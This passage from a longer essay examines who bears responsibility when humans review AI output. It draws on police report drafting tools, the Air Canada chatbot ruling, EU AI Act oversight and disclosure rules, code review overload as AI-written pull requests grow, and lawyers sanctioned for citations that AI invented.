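Someone else may also decide which answers a reviewer sees. In *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions from the British parliament into policy topics under eight set-ups. Yorke then applied one rule for sending doubtful answers to a human reviewer. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the set-up, although accuracy stayed between 68% and 70%. With around 30% of answers wrong, a reviewer who received only 0.9% of them could have seen at most about 3% of the errors. It makes no sense to blame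 that reviewer for the rest. Nobody reviewed the answers in this study, so it tests only the routing.

Reviewers also need the power to reject a system's output. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that productivity targets and pressure from superiors can make it rational for officials to go along with a system. The officials remain formally responsible, but they expect to lose more than they gain by questioning the output. The article is an opinion piece about public agencies, but its argument applies equally to an analyst whose manager complains about every late brief.

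Blaming Ruth is fair if she had the filing, the knowledge and enough time, could have refused to sign, and signed after four seconds anyway. Without those conditions, blaming her is hard to defend, though it may still have some use. If she can refuse, the threat of a penalty gives her a reason to tell Colin that three minutes isn't enough, and he may then change the schedule. If she can't refuse, the penalty works only if it falls on Colin, because he sets the schedule.

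Nyilasy's participants took on extra responsibility for a mistake even though nothing in the story suggested that it was theirs, so the absence of complaints doesn't show that the blame is fair.

### What a signature proves without the first draft

Blame is hard to assign if nobody can tell what the AI wrote and what the reviewer changed. Police reports are one example. In 2024 Axon, a maker of body cameras and Tasers, launched Draft One, which uses a language model to draft a report from the audio of an officer's camera. The officer fills in the gaps, edits the text and signs it. In Axon's standard acknowledgement, officers confirm that they have reviewed the report, believe it matches their memory of the events, and are willing to testify to its accuracy.

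In principle, that is a large personal stake. A police report can influence whether a prosecutor charges someone, and a defence lawyer can question the officer about it under oath. The officer was also at the scene and so knows things that Ruth could only learn from a filing.

But the signature covers only the final version. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep the original draft. According to the group, an Axon product manager said the company did this deliberately to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors.

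Suppose a police report says that a man threatened the officer, but the recording contains no threat. If the officer blames the software, a court without the software's first draft has no easy way to check. With the draft, the court could see whether the threat came from the software and the officer missed it, which is a failure of review, or the officer added it, which may be a lie. Losing the draft also hurts careful officers, because it leaves no record of the errors they caught.

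California's Senate Bill 524, in effect since January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first draft of any report written with the help of AI for as long as they keep the official report. The report must disclose that AI helped to write it, and the officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings went into the report. A draft does not count as the officer's own statement, so keeping it doesn't commit the officer to everything the model wrote.

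A saved draft still can't prove that anyone checked it. If the draft and the signed report are identical, either the draft was good or the officer didn't read it. It's easier to tell which over many reports. If one officer never changes a word in 200 reports, while colleagues doing similar work correct one in ten, a supervisor has good reason to compare some of that officer's reports with the recordings. Colin could do the same with Ruth's briefs if the firm keeps the model's drafts with the signed versions.

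### The company answers to the customer

To hold a company responsible for a wrong answer, a customer who relied on it usually doesn't need to know which employee let it through. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares in 2022, after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The policy on another page of the airline's website didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

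Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by the chatbot. In its 2024 decision, the tribunal read this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

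The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows the advantage of holding the organisation liable. No employee had read the chatbot's reply before Moffatt did, so if only a negligent reviewer could be liable, Moffatt would have recovered nothing. The organisation also chose the system and could have paid for better checks.

Liability of this kind reaches a reviewer only if the organisation passes it on. If a pension fund wins compensation from Ruth's firm, the firm may discipline her, hire a second analyst, or treat the payment as a cost of doing business. Even the firm's own stake may be small, since few customers would bring a claim over a few hundred dollars. (Lawyers are an exception, because they owe duties to the court personally.)

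The company that supplied the AI may also be held responsible. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, describes the case of Derek Mobley, who was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. In June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Workday must answer claims that its tools screened people unlawfully. The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that Workday discriminated. If such claims succeed, vendors will find it harder to leave all the responsibility with their customers' human reviewers.

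### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

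Together, these articles address much of what creates a moral crumple zone. They give the overseer means and power, and they do not provide for increasing the overseer's personal penalty. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks should make each person less likely to rely on the other, although both will still have seen the system's proposed match.

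None of this is binding yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly beforehand. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, covered by Annex I. A tool that drafts briefs on ferry companies would not normally be high-risk, so Article 14 is unlikely ever to protect Ruth.

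### Reviewed text needs no label

Article 50(4) is closer to her work, and it has applied since 2 August 2026. Organisations that use AI to generate or alter text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for the publication. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, puts the maximum fine for breaking Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

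Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) require a reviewer with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the substance of the text. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar doesn't count as review, and neither does a check by another AI system, a quick approval, or the mere existence of an editorial policy. If an AI system makes a substantive change after the sign-off, the exemption for reviewed text no longer holds.

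A brief sent only to one pension fund is not published in this sense, and the Commission excludes a consultant's advice to a client from the rule. The same brief could count as published if the firm sold it by subscription to a large and open-ended group of readers, because the Commission includes paid texts. The rule would also cover an AI-altered report for investors on Calder's own website.

The exemption lets organisations leave out the label if they check the text and take responsibility for it, but the same person need not do both. The Commission allows an individual, an editorial board or a company to hold editorial responsibility, and says that the responsible party's identity and contact details should be easy to find. In one of its examples, an editor-in-chief controls the text and the newspaper's publisher is responsible for it. Readers can therefore find out where to complain,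 but the person who checked the text may remain anonymous and have no personal stake.

Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether a review took place. Organisations can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice that the Commission and the European AI Board have recognised, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that signatories commit to policies for human review before publication. But under the guidelines a policy alone isn't a review, so a regulator would need something like Ruth's list of page numbers to confirm that anyone had followed the policy.

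When the European Commission approved the content of its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July 2026, it said that they would apply only after formal adoption, once every language version was ready. The Commission now describes them as adopted, although they are available in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, all except Romanian. The guidelines interpret the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could still read it differently.

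### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight. He concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as reliably spotting a system's mistakes, and that by assuming they can, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency that faces objections to an unreliable tool can promise that a person will review every decision, which greatly weakens the objections without improving the tool. If the tool later causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

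Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed, before adopting it. The public could then examine that evidence and reject the plan.

Current rules still leave much of this to organisations. Yorke also analysed 37 British and EU documents on the use of AI in public services. Both sets called for testing and oversight but did not consistently cover how cases reach a reviewer. They also left important choices about measures and acceptable thresholds to providers and public bodies. Article 14 likewise requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

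Defenders of oversight rules reply, with good reason, that imperfect review still catches errors. A rule that gives reviewers training, time and the authority to stop a decision also helps protect them from becoming moral crumple zones. Without such a rule, an organisation could keep the reviewers, take away their authority and blame them anyway. Naming a person also gives people harmed by a wrong decision someone to appeal to.

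Whether a rule requiring human review reduces errors depends on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose a tool makes errors in 10% of cases, and reviewers with three minutes per case reduce the error rate to 5.5%. If the agency would otherwise have used the tool without review, the rule prevents nearly half the errors. But if public opposition would have stopped the agency from using the tool without the promise of review, and staff working without the tool make errors in only 3% of cases, the rule nearly doubles the error rate by allowing the tool to be used.

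Before committing itself, an agency could measure those rates by running the tool on old cases with known correct answers, giving reviewers the time and information they would have at work, and counting the errors they miss. Green's proposal would require such evidence. Existing rules could also require it while keeping human review.

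## When AI output grows faster than reviewers can check it

Even a reviewer with good incentives and the power to reject a draft needs time to read it. AI can use up that time by producing more to review. The best records of this come from software, where most proposed changes leave a trail of comments and approvals, but Ruth's time is limited in the same way.

### Twice the briefs, half the minutes

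Suppose Ruth has four hours a day to check briefs, and 20 arrive each day. She can spend 12 minutes on each, which is close to the best time under the checking model when one draft in ten has an error. About 0.9% of the briefs then go out with an error, or roughly one a week.

Colin now sells twice as many briefs without hiring anyone. Ruth gets 40 a day and has six minutes to check each one, and 3% go out wrong. That is about six wrong briefs a week, so doubling the number of briefs has increased the number of missed errors more than sixfold.

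She could insist on 12 minutes per brief, but she would then finish 20 a day while another 20 joined the queue. After four weeks, 400 briefs would be waiting, and a new order would take four weeks. Or she could check half the briefs properly and sign the rest unread, in which case about 11 wrong briefs would go out each week, even though the release log would show no backlog and no missing initials.

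Some evidence from patent offices suggests that reviewers with less time do worse work. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on examiners whose promotions leave them fewer hours for each application. After a promotion they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average.

### Cheap to write, slow to understand

Programmers used to have to learn a good deal about a software project before they could propose a plausible change to it. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) points out that this effort helped limit how much maintainers had to review. An AI agent can now write the change without the contributor learning anything, but the reviewer still has to work out whether it does what it should, fits the rest of the program and will be maintainable.

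Work has therefore shifted from the contributor to the reviewer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) calls this transferred work "reviewability debt". A pull request creates this debt when it looks complete but lacks a reason for the change, proper testing or anyone to maintain the code. One reviewer surveyed for the paper called the exchange unfair "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

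Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, describe organisations in which people who are good at prompting produce plausible 50-page reports in 15 to 30 minutes, sometimes on subjects they don't know. Experts then spend hours correcting and rewriting them. The writer used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but Tate and Yang say this split has now reversed.

AI can reduce the total time a report takes while increasing the number of reviewers needed. Suppose a report used to take the writer eight hours and the reviewer two, and with AI it takes the writer half an hour and the reviewer four. The total falls from ten hours to four and a half. But one reviewer used to keep up with four full-time writers, and it would now take eight reviewers to keep up with one writer.

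Tate and Yang of Victoria University of Wellington report that overloaded reviewers sometimes just "let it go". Some burn out and leave, and the junior colleagues who replace them may be more willing to trust the AI and sign off quickly. Tate and Yang's article is a comment piece that draws on an industry panel and conversations with organisations. It explains how overload can lead to more overload, but it can't show how common this is.

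### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has much better data, though from only one company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

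The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-created. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

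The table shows what people did with these pull requests, scaled so that the early total is 100. The later figures are approximate.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 145 |
| None | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

About nine times as many pull requests went without human review in early 2026 as in early 2025. Throughout that period, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. An approval without a comment is as hard to interpret as Ruth's initials, since the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong. But reviewers seem to have met most of the extra demand by approving without comment, which takes the least time.

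AI tools filled much of the gap. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and towards the end the company began to allow some changes with AI review and automatic approval.

When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Human review therefore seems to have thinned because of the volume of work, not because reviewers trust AI code more.

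### Does a flat revert rate mean flat quality?

Developers can revert, or undo, a merged change that causes trouble. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while output doubled. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-labelled pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out less visible problems.

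The number of reverts can grow even when the share of changes reverted is stable or falling. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so the share fell.

Developers also revert only the faults that somebody notices. In a hypothetical case, a team merges 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, and people later notice 80 of the faults. The next year it merges 2,000 changes with 200 faults, but fewer people read the code and they again notice only 80. The recorded fault rate has fallen from 8% to 4%, while undetected faults have risen from 20 to 120. *Flow-by-Flow* argues algebraically that an institution responds to the errors it observes, and that these can stay level while unobserved errors multiply.

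Developers who notice a fault may not revert the change, since patching the code may be easier if an AI agent can write the repair in minutes. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold at the company, faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Other damage takes longer to appear, such as a security hole that nobody has exploited yet or code that nobody understands well enough to change.

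The flat rate is still some evidence that AI code wasn't breaking the product far more often, because developers would probably have undone a larger share of it if it had been. The company may also have lost little when human review declined. More than half of the human-reviewed pull requests in early 2025 had drawn no comment from a person, so those reviews may never have caught many serious faults. To find out, the company could take a random sample of merged changes and have someone review each one slowly, as in the audits of Ruth's briefs.

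### Reviews in open-source projects

Open-source projects usually let anyone propose a change, called a pull request, so they cannot easily control how many they receive. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular projects. It found no recorded review for 61% of them. Another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and the remaining 16% had some visible human involvement.

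Those figures mainly reflect differences between projects, not neglect of AI-written changes in particular. Within the same projects, 71% of AI-written pull requests received a review, compared with 65% of human-written ones, and a person took part in about 30% of cases for both. In the remaining projects, about 74% of the AI-written pull requests had no recorded review. Duma and colleagues also had to count silent approvals as no review, so a person may have read some of the changes counted as unreviewed.

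People's behavior in the reviews differed more. A quarter of the human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Someone who instructs an agent is involved in the change but may never judge the result. Of the pull requests that were reviewed, people alone reviewed 8% of the AI-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones.

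Reviewing AI code can also take more back-and-forth. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. Conversations in which a person reviewed AI-written code were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code. In one of them, which lasted 16 turns, a reviewer asked for part of a change to go into a separate pull request, and the agent offered to create one but could not.

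Afroz and colleagues used weekly figures from 2023 and 2024 for 294 popular projects to project contributions in 2025. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests in 2025 than projected, or about 520 extra a week. Among people who contributed to a project only once, maintainers merged roughly 40% of pull requests, compared with a projected share of roughly half. The difference was about nine percentage points, or 18% of the projected share.

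Afroz and colleagues could not see who had used AI, so the decline may have other causes. Even if AI is responsible, the decline could have happened because the one-time contributors sent worse code or because tired maintainers became quicker to reject their code.

One-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 additional pull requests a week, and repeat contributors sent the rest. A one-time contribution may take longer to review because the maintainer doesn't know the contributor, but a project that turned away every stranger would still face most of the increase.

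### Review at the AI developers

Companies that build AI models rely heavily on AI to write their own code. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. Daily code contributions per engineer were over 45 times the 2024 level.

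Given that last figure, an engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need 45 hours a day to read the same share at the same speed. Anthropic's engineers must be reading a smaller share of the code, reading it much faster, or leaving much of the checking to tests and AI reviewers.

Google DeepMind has published a different measure, the share of code changes that still needed a human to steer or contribute. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that this share was about 88%, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. The figure doesn't show how many changes a person reviewed, because an engineer can steer an agent at the start and never read what it produces.

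Neither company's figures measure the quality of review. They omit the share of changes that a person read before release, the time spent on each, how often review led to a correction, and how many faults got through. More is known about the share of changes read before release at the anonymous company studied by He and colleagues, but the number of faults that got through there is also unknown.

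### Disclosure

Afroz and colleagues asked 229 people who work on open-source software how likely they were to adopt various responses. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for nine of those responses.

| Response | Likely to adopt |
|---|---|
| Stricter automatic tests | 73% |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs unread | 71% |
| Making contributors show that they understand the change | 67% |
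| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% |
| Making contributors explain their plans before review | 62% |
| Flagging risky submissions for closer review | 58% |
| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% |
| Verifying contributors' identity or requiring an endorsement | 39% |
| Sharing the sorting work among more people | 34% |

The two most popular responses require almost no extra work from maintainers. Finding more people to help is the least popular, presumably because too few people are available.

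Projects can also easily ask contributors to disclose their use of AI. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular projects. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 51% required contributors to disclose them. Some asked for disclosure only if the AI's part was "significant" or "meaningful", which leaves contributors to decide what counts.

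Disclosing AI use may help a reviewer decide where to look, but it doesn't shorten the code or give the reviewer more time. At a company where AI writes 90% of the changes, the label hardly separates one change from another. Disclosure may also put honest contributors at a disadvantage. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners whether they would accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automatic tests. For changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does, 52% would accept one from a person and 20% would accept one from an AI. The AI question always came second and put more emphasis on explanation, so the true gap is probably smaller. But contributors who expect such a reaction have a reason not to disclose. Deno, a software project in Hora and Robbes's sample, requires disclosure and promises that using AI carries no penalty.

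### An owner who can explain the change

Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey were willing to review AI-written code if someone visibly understood it and would take responsibility for it, and they did not want to ban it. Before starting a review, 57% wanted a clear description of the change, 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it, and 32% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. Only 19% applied the same entry criteria regardless of who or what had written the code.

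*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports on 239 practitioners, probably from the same survey. Most of them trusted AI-written pull requests less at first but checked them in largely the same ways. All of these findings are self-reported, and they don't show that having a named owner reduces faults.

Many projects have nevertheless turned the idea into a rule. In Hora and Robbes's sample, 74% of the policies required a person to take part in preparing the contribution. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, tell people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes without AI.

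A rule like this returns some of the work to the contributor, who has to read the code before sending it. That makes the rule more useful than disclosure, if maintainers can tell real understanding from an AI-written explanation. Survey respondents relied on behaviour that is harder to fake. When judging a newcomer's AI-written pull request, 82% gave great weight to a professional response to early feedback and 81% to evidence of testing. Only 23% gave much weight to an active profile on GitHub, which hosts many of these projects.

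Ownership also requires consequences for the person who submitted the code. An employee who merges faulty code will still be there when it fails, but a stranger with a free account may have disappeared. Banning the account has no effect on someone who wasn't coming back. Such a contributor has little or no personal stake in the code, regardless of any ownership statement, and the maintainer bears the consequences.

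### Choosing what a person reads

When reviewers don't have time to read everything closely, they can concentrate on the changes most likely to do harm. Of those who proposed a new team rule in Rahman and colleagues' survey, 15% wanted to send risky changes, such as those affecting passwords or permissions, to a suitable expert or decision-maker. A third wanted evidence suited to the type of change, such as a plan for undoing a database update.

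Checking only the riskiest items catches more errors than a quick look at everything if the team can predict well enough where the errors are. Ruth, with 40 briefs and four hours, could spend 12 minutes on each of the 20 that look riskiest and sign the others unread. If 90% of the errors are in those 20, fewer than four wrong briefs a week go out, compared with six if she spends six minutes on each of the 40. If only 70% are, about seven go out. She does better to check all 40 equally if the share is below about 77%.

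Colin would need to know that percentage before relying on the method, and Ruth can't learn it from the briefs she reads. She would have to check a few randomly chosen briefs from the supposedly safe ones each week. Similarly, He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

### Letting AI review first

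AI reviewers aren't limited by working hours, but people still have to deal with their comments. In Zhong and colleagues' data, AI agents made 88,011 specific suggestions for changing code and people made 25,673. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones. The number of adopted suggestions was therefore about the same, at roughly 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people, but AI agents made about five unadopted suggestions for every adopted one, while people made fewer than one.

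Developers may have ignored some good suggestions from AI agents, since more than 85% of the conversations that an agent started ended after its first comment. The AI suggestions they did adopt made the code longer and more complex than adopted human suggestions did.

AI review saves human time when it catches a fault before a person starts reading, or when it lets the person safely skip some checks. The second use needs better evidence, because a clean report could make people check less. The AI reviewer may also miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. In 94% of the conversations Zhong and colleagues found in which an AI agent reviewed AI-written code, the agent was commenting on its own work.

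### Limiting what comes in

The remaining option is to accept fewer contributions. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 policies in open-source projects and counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions. The most common was closing pull requests aggressively (48%), followed by banning users (21%) and refusing fully autonomous agents (14%). Some projects also cap the number of pull requests or restrict new contributors. Others have closed a submission channel altogether. Afroz and colleagues report that curl, a widely used data transfer tool, stopped paying rewards for security reports after the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

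*Flow-by-Flow* gives a mathematical argument for limiting the inflow instead of only adding reviewers. Review can keep up as long as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of submissions in a period, L is the reviewer time that each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If the total load V × L grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the moment when it exceeds capacity by only 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load, with growth continuing at the same rate afterwards, delays it by 11.4 years. Capping the number of submissions stops V from growing at all, so the load can rise only if each submission takes longer to review.

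The paper applies this to places such as patent offices, courts and academic journals, where almost anyone can submit material and mistakes have serious consequences. It proposes capping the total load, not just the number of documents. The institution would estimate each submission's load from features it can count, such as pages, claims and references. It would not judge quality at this stage, because having people do so would use up the time the cap is meant to protect, and an AI might get it wrong. People wanting to submit more than the cap allows might face a waiting period tied to their identity.

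This would buy time but not solve the problem. In a simulation, the design kept the load within capacity for a median of three years longer than strengthening human review alone did. That result depends on assumed growth rates, and in most simulated cases the advantage disappeared if the cap's effect faded within about six years. The estimate of load is also untested. A short submission can be harder to judge than a long one, and submitters would have reason to trim whatever the institution counted. Waiting periods also raise privacy and fairness concerns, especially for people with urgent cases.

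Colin has an easier problem than a patent office, because he decides how many briefs to sell. If Ruth can check only 20 a day, he can stop at 20, raise the price or hire another analyst. The software company had the same choice, but it set a target for merged pull requests and none for review. Alongside any target for output, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly.

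### Who the gates keep out

The main objection to such limits is that they hurt newcomers most. A first-time contributor has no reputation, has nobody to vouch for them, and is likely to make mistakes that look careless. Judging from Afroz and colleagues' figures, maintainers merged about 13% fewer pull requests from one-time contributors in 2025 than expected from the earlier trend, even though these contributors sent more.

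Losing casual contributors does a project little harm in the short term. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study of popular projects in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors but wrote under 2% of the accepted changes. The harm comes later, because today's maintainers were once newcomers. Afroz and colleagues call this a "rigidity trap": the project looks healthy for years while the supply of future maintainers runs out.

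Newcomers may also be learning less from the reviews they do receive. Afroz and colleagues studied a mailing list for open-source mentors, where people wrote that a beginner's code used to show what they had misunderstood, but AI-written code hides those gaps. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, some reviewers said they had stopped writing long, educational comments on code that looked like unedited AI output.

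Projects can limit the time they spend on AI-generated contributions without rejecting them all. When Rahman and colleagues asked how respondents would handle suspected AI-generated pull requests from newcomers, the most popular response, at 56%, was to first ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change. Only 13% would close pull requests that looked like unedited AI output. Asking first gives people who want to learn a way to contribute, and the maintainer only has to write a short question instead of a full review. Rahman and colleagues report that Robles and German studied the reasons behind projects' AI policies and found that they included protecting maintainers' attention and preserving a way for newcomers to learn.

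The survey answers may be more lenient than actual practice, since closing pull requests is the most common measure in the written policies. Individual reviewers may want to give people a chance, while overloaded projects decide they can't. A project that closes a newcomer's pull request can at least tell them what was missing and let them try again.

Companies face a similar problem when they stop hiring juniors because AI can write the first draft. Tate and Yang ask where the next generation of expert reviewers will come from. Ruth can judge a brief on a ferry operator partly because she used to write such briefs herself.

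## Courts as a test of personal penalties

A lawyer who files a brief in court has more to lose from a missed error than Ruth does. The lawyer's name is on the brief, an opponent is paid to look for its weaknesses, and a judge can impose a fine or refer the lawyer to a disciplinary body. Even so, a personal stake doesn't seem to be enough to make people check AI output. Courts around the world have dealt with more than 2,300 cases involving material that AI made up, such as citations to decisions that don't exist, and lawyers were responsible for a good share of them.

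### What a signature certifies

In US federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Robertson (2026), a federal magistrate judge, explains in *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* that anyone who presents a filing certifies that it is the product of reasonable inquiry, that evidence supports its factual claims, and that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The rule applies to people who represent themselves as well as to lawyers.

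Rule 11 is closer to process accountability than to outcome accountability, because a lawyer can make a reasonable inquiry and still be wrong. In one California case, a lawyer cited a nonexistent criminal case because the legal research service Bloomberg Law had reported it. The court refused to impose sanctions because it found the lawyer neither reckless nor dishonest. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) concludes that courts have imposed sanctions when the errors were numerous or serious, or when the lawyer gave evasive answers about them, but that failing to verify AI output does not automatically lead to sanctions.

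### Asking the chatbot

The first widely publicised case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injured knee. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting brief. Elrod (2026), chief judge of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, recalls in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the brief cited seven cases that did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a real judge on the panel that had supposedly decided it.

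The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and ChatGPT had said yes. When the judge ordered the lawyers to produce copies of the decisions, they filed text that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 after finding that they had acted in bad faith by standing by the cases after the airline's lawyers questioned them.

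Asking the chatbot could not have exposed the error, even though it felt like a check, because the answer came from the same source as the mistake. The lawyer said he thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine, and someone who believes that has little reason to check its output, whatever the penalty. The colleague who signed relied instead on the other lawyer's research and did not read the cases.

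Publicity should have corrected the false belief. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison suspected that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes, an assumption he later called naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). In 2026, Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risk had ever been an excuse, it no longer was.

### More than 2,300 cases

Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November.

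New cases seem to have declined during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

The most recent figures will probably rise, because some decisions take time to find. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but Charlotin had logged only 117 cases for the period since 1 October. If he counted both figures the same way, at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The third quarter would need another 59 cases to match the second, so the decline may be real but smaller than it looks.

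### Have the penalties deterred anyone?

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found that the number of filings with fabricated citations had grown every year despite well-publicised sanctions. They quote judges who raised penalties because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

The growth doesn't show that the penalties failed. The number of recorded cases depends on how many filings people write with AI, what share of those contain an error nobody caught before filing, and how often a court notices the error and writes about it. Penalties are meant to reduce the share with errors, but the other two have also been changing.

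AI use has grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* examined complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) in Santa Clara County, California. In 2022 almost none of them looked as if AI had helped to write them, but by 2026 over a third did. If lawyers filed six times as many AI-assisted briefs as before and courts recorded four times as many errors, the rate of recorded errors per AI-assisted brief would have fallen by a third, but the real multiples are unknown. The Stanford researchers found that one detector could flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings, and had to calibrate their estimate against filings with known AI errors.

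Detection has probably improved too, because judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, but it is still incomplete. In one Kansas case, the court did not determine whether a brief contained invented material, but Charlotin ran it through a citation checker he had developed and found at least two fabrications and several misrepresentations.

The decline in 2026 is equally hard to interpret. Lawyers may be checking more, or AI tools may be inventing fewer cases. Judges may have begun to mention invented citations only in passing, in decisions that Charlotin's database generally leaves out. The errors may also have become harder to spot. Elrod observed that false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases are now common and harder to recognise than invented cases.

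Liu and colleagues' experiment offers limited support for the idea that models have improved. They gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early models were fabricated or mismatched, compared with 1.23% from the best model of 2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. The experiment ended before the decline in Charlotin's figures began, so better models in 2026 could still explain the decline, in which case it would not be evidence for or against deterrence.

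### People without a licence to lose

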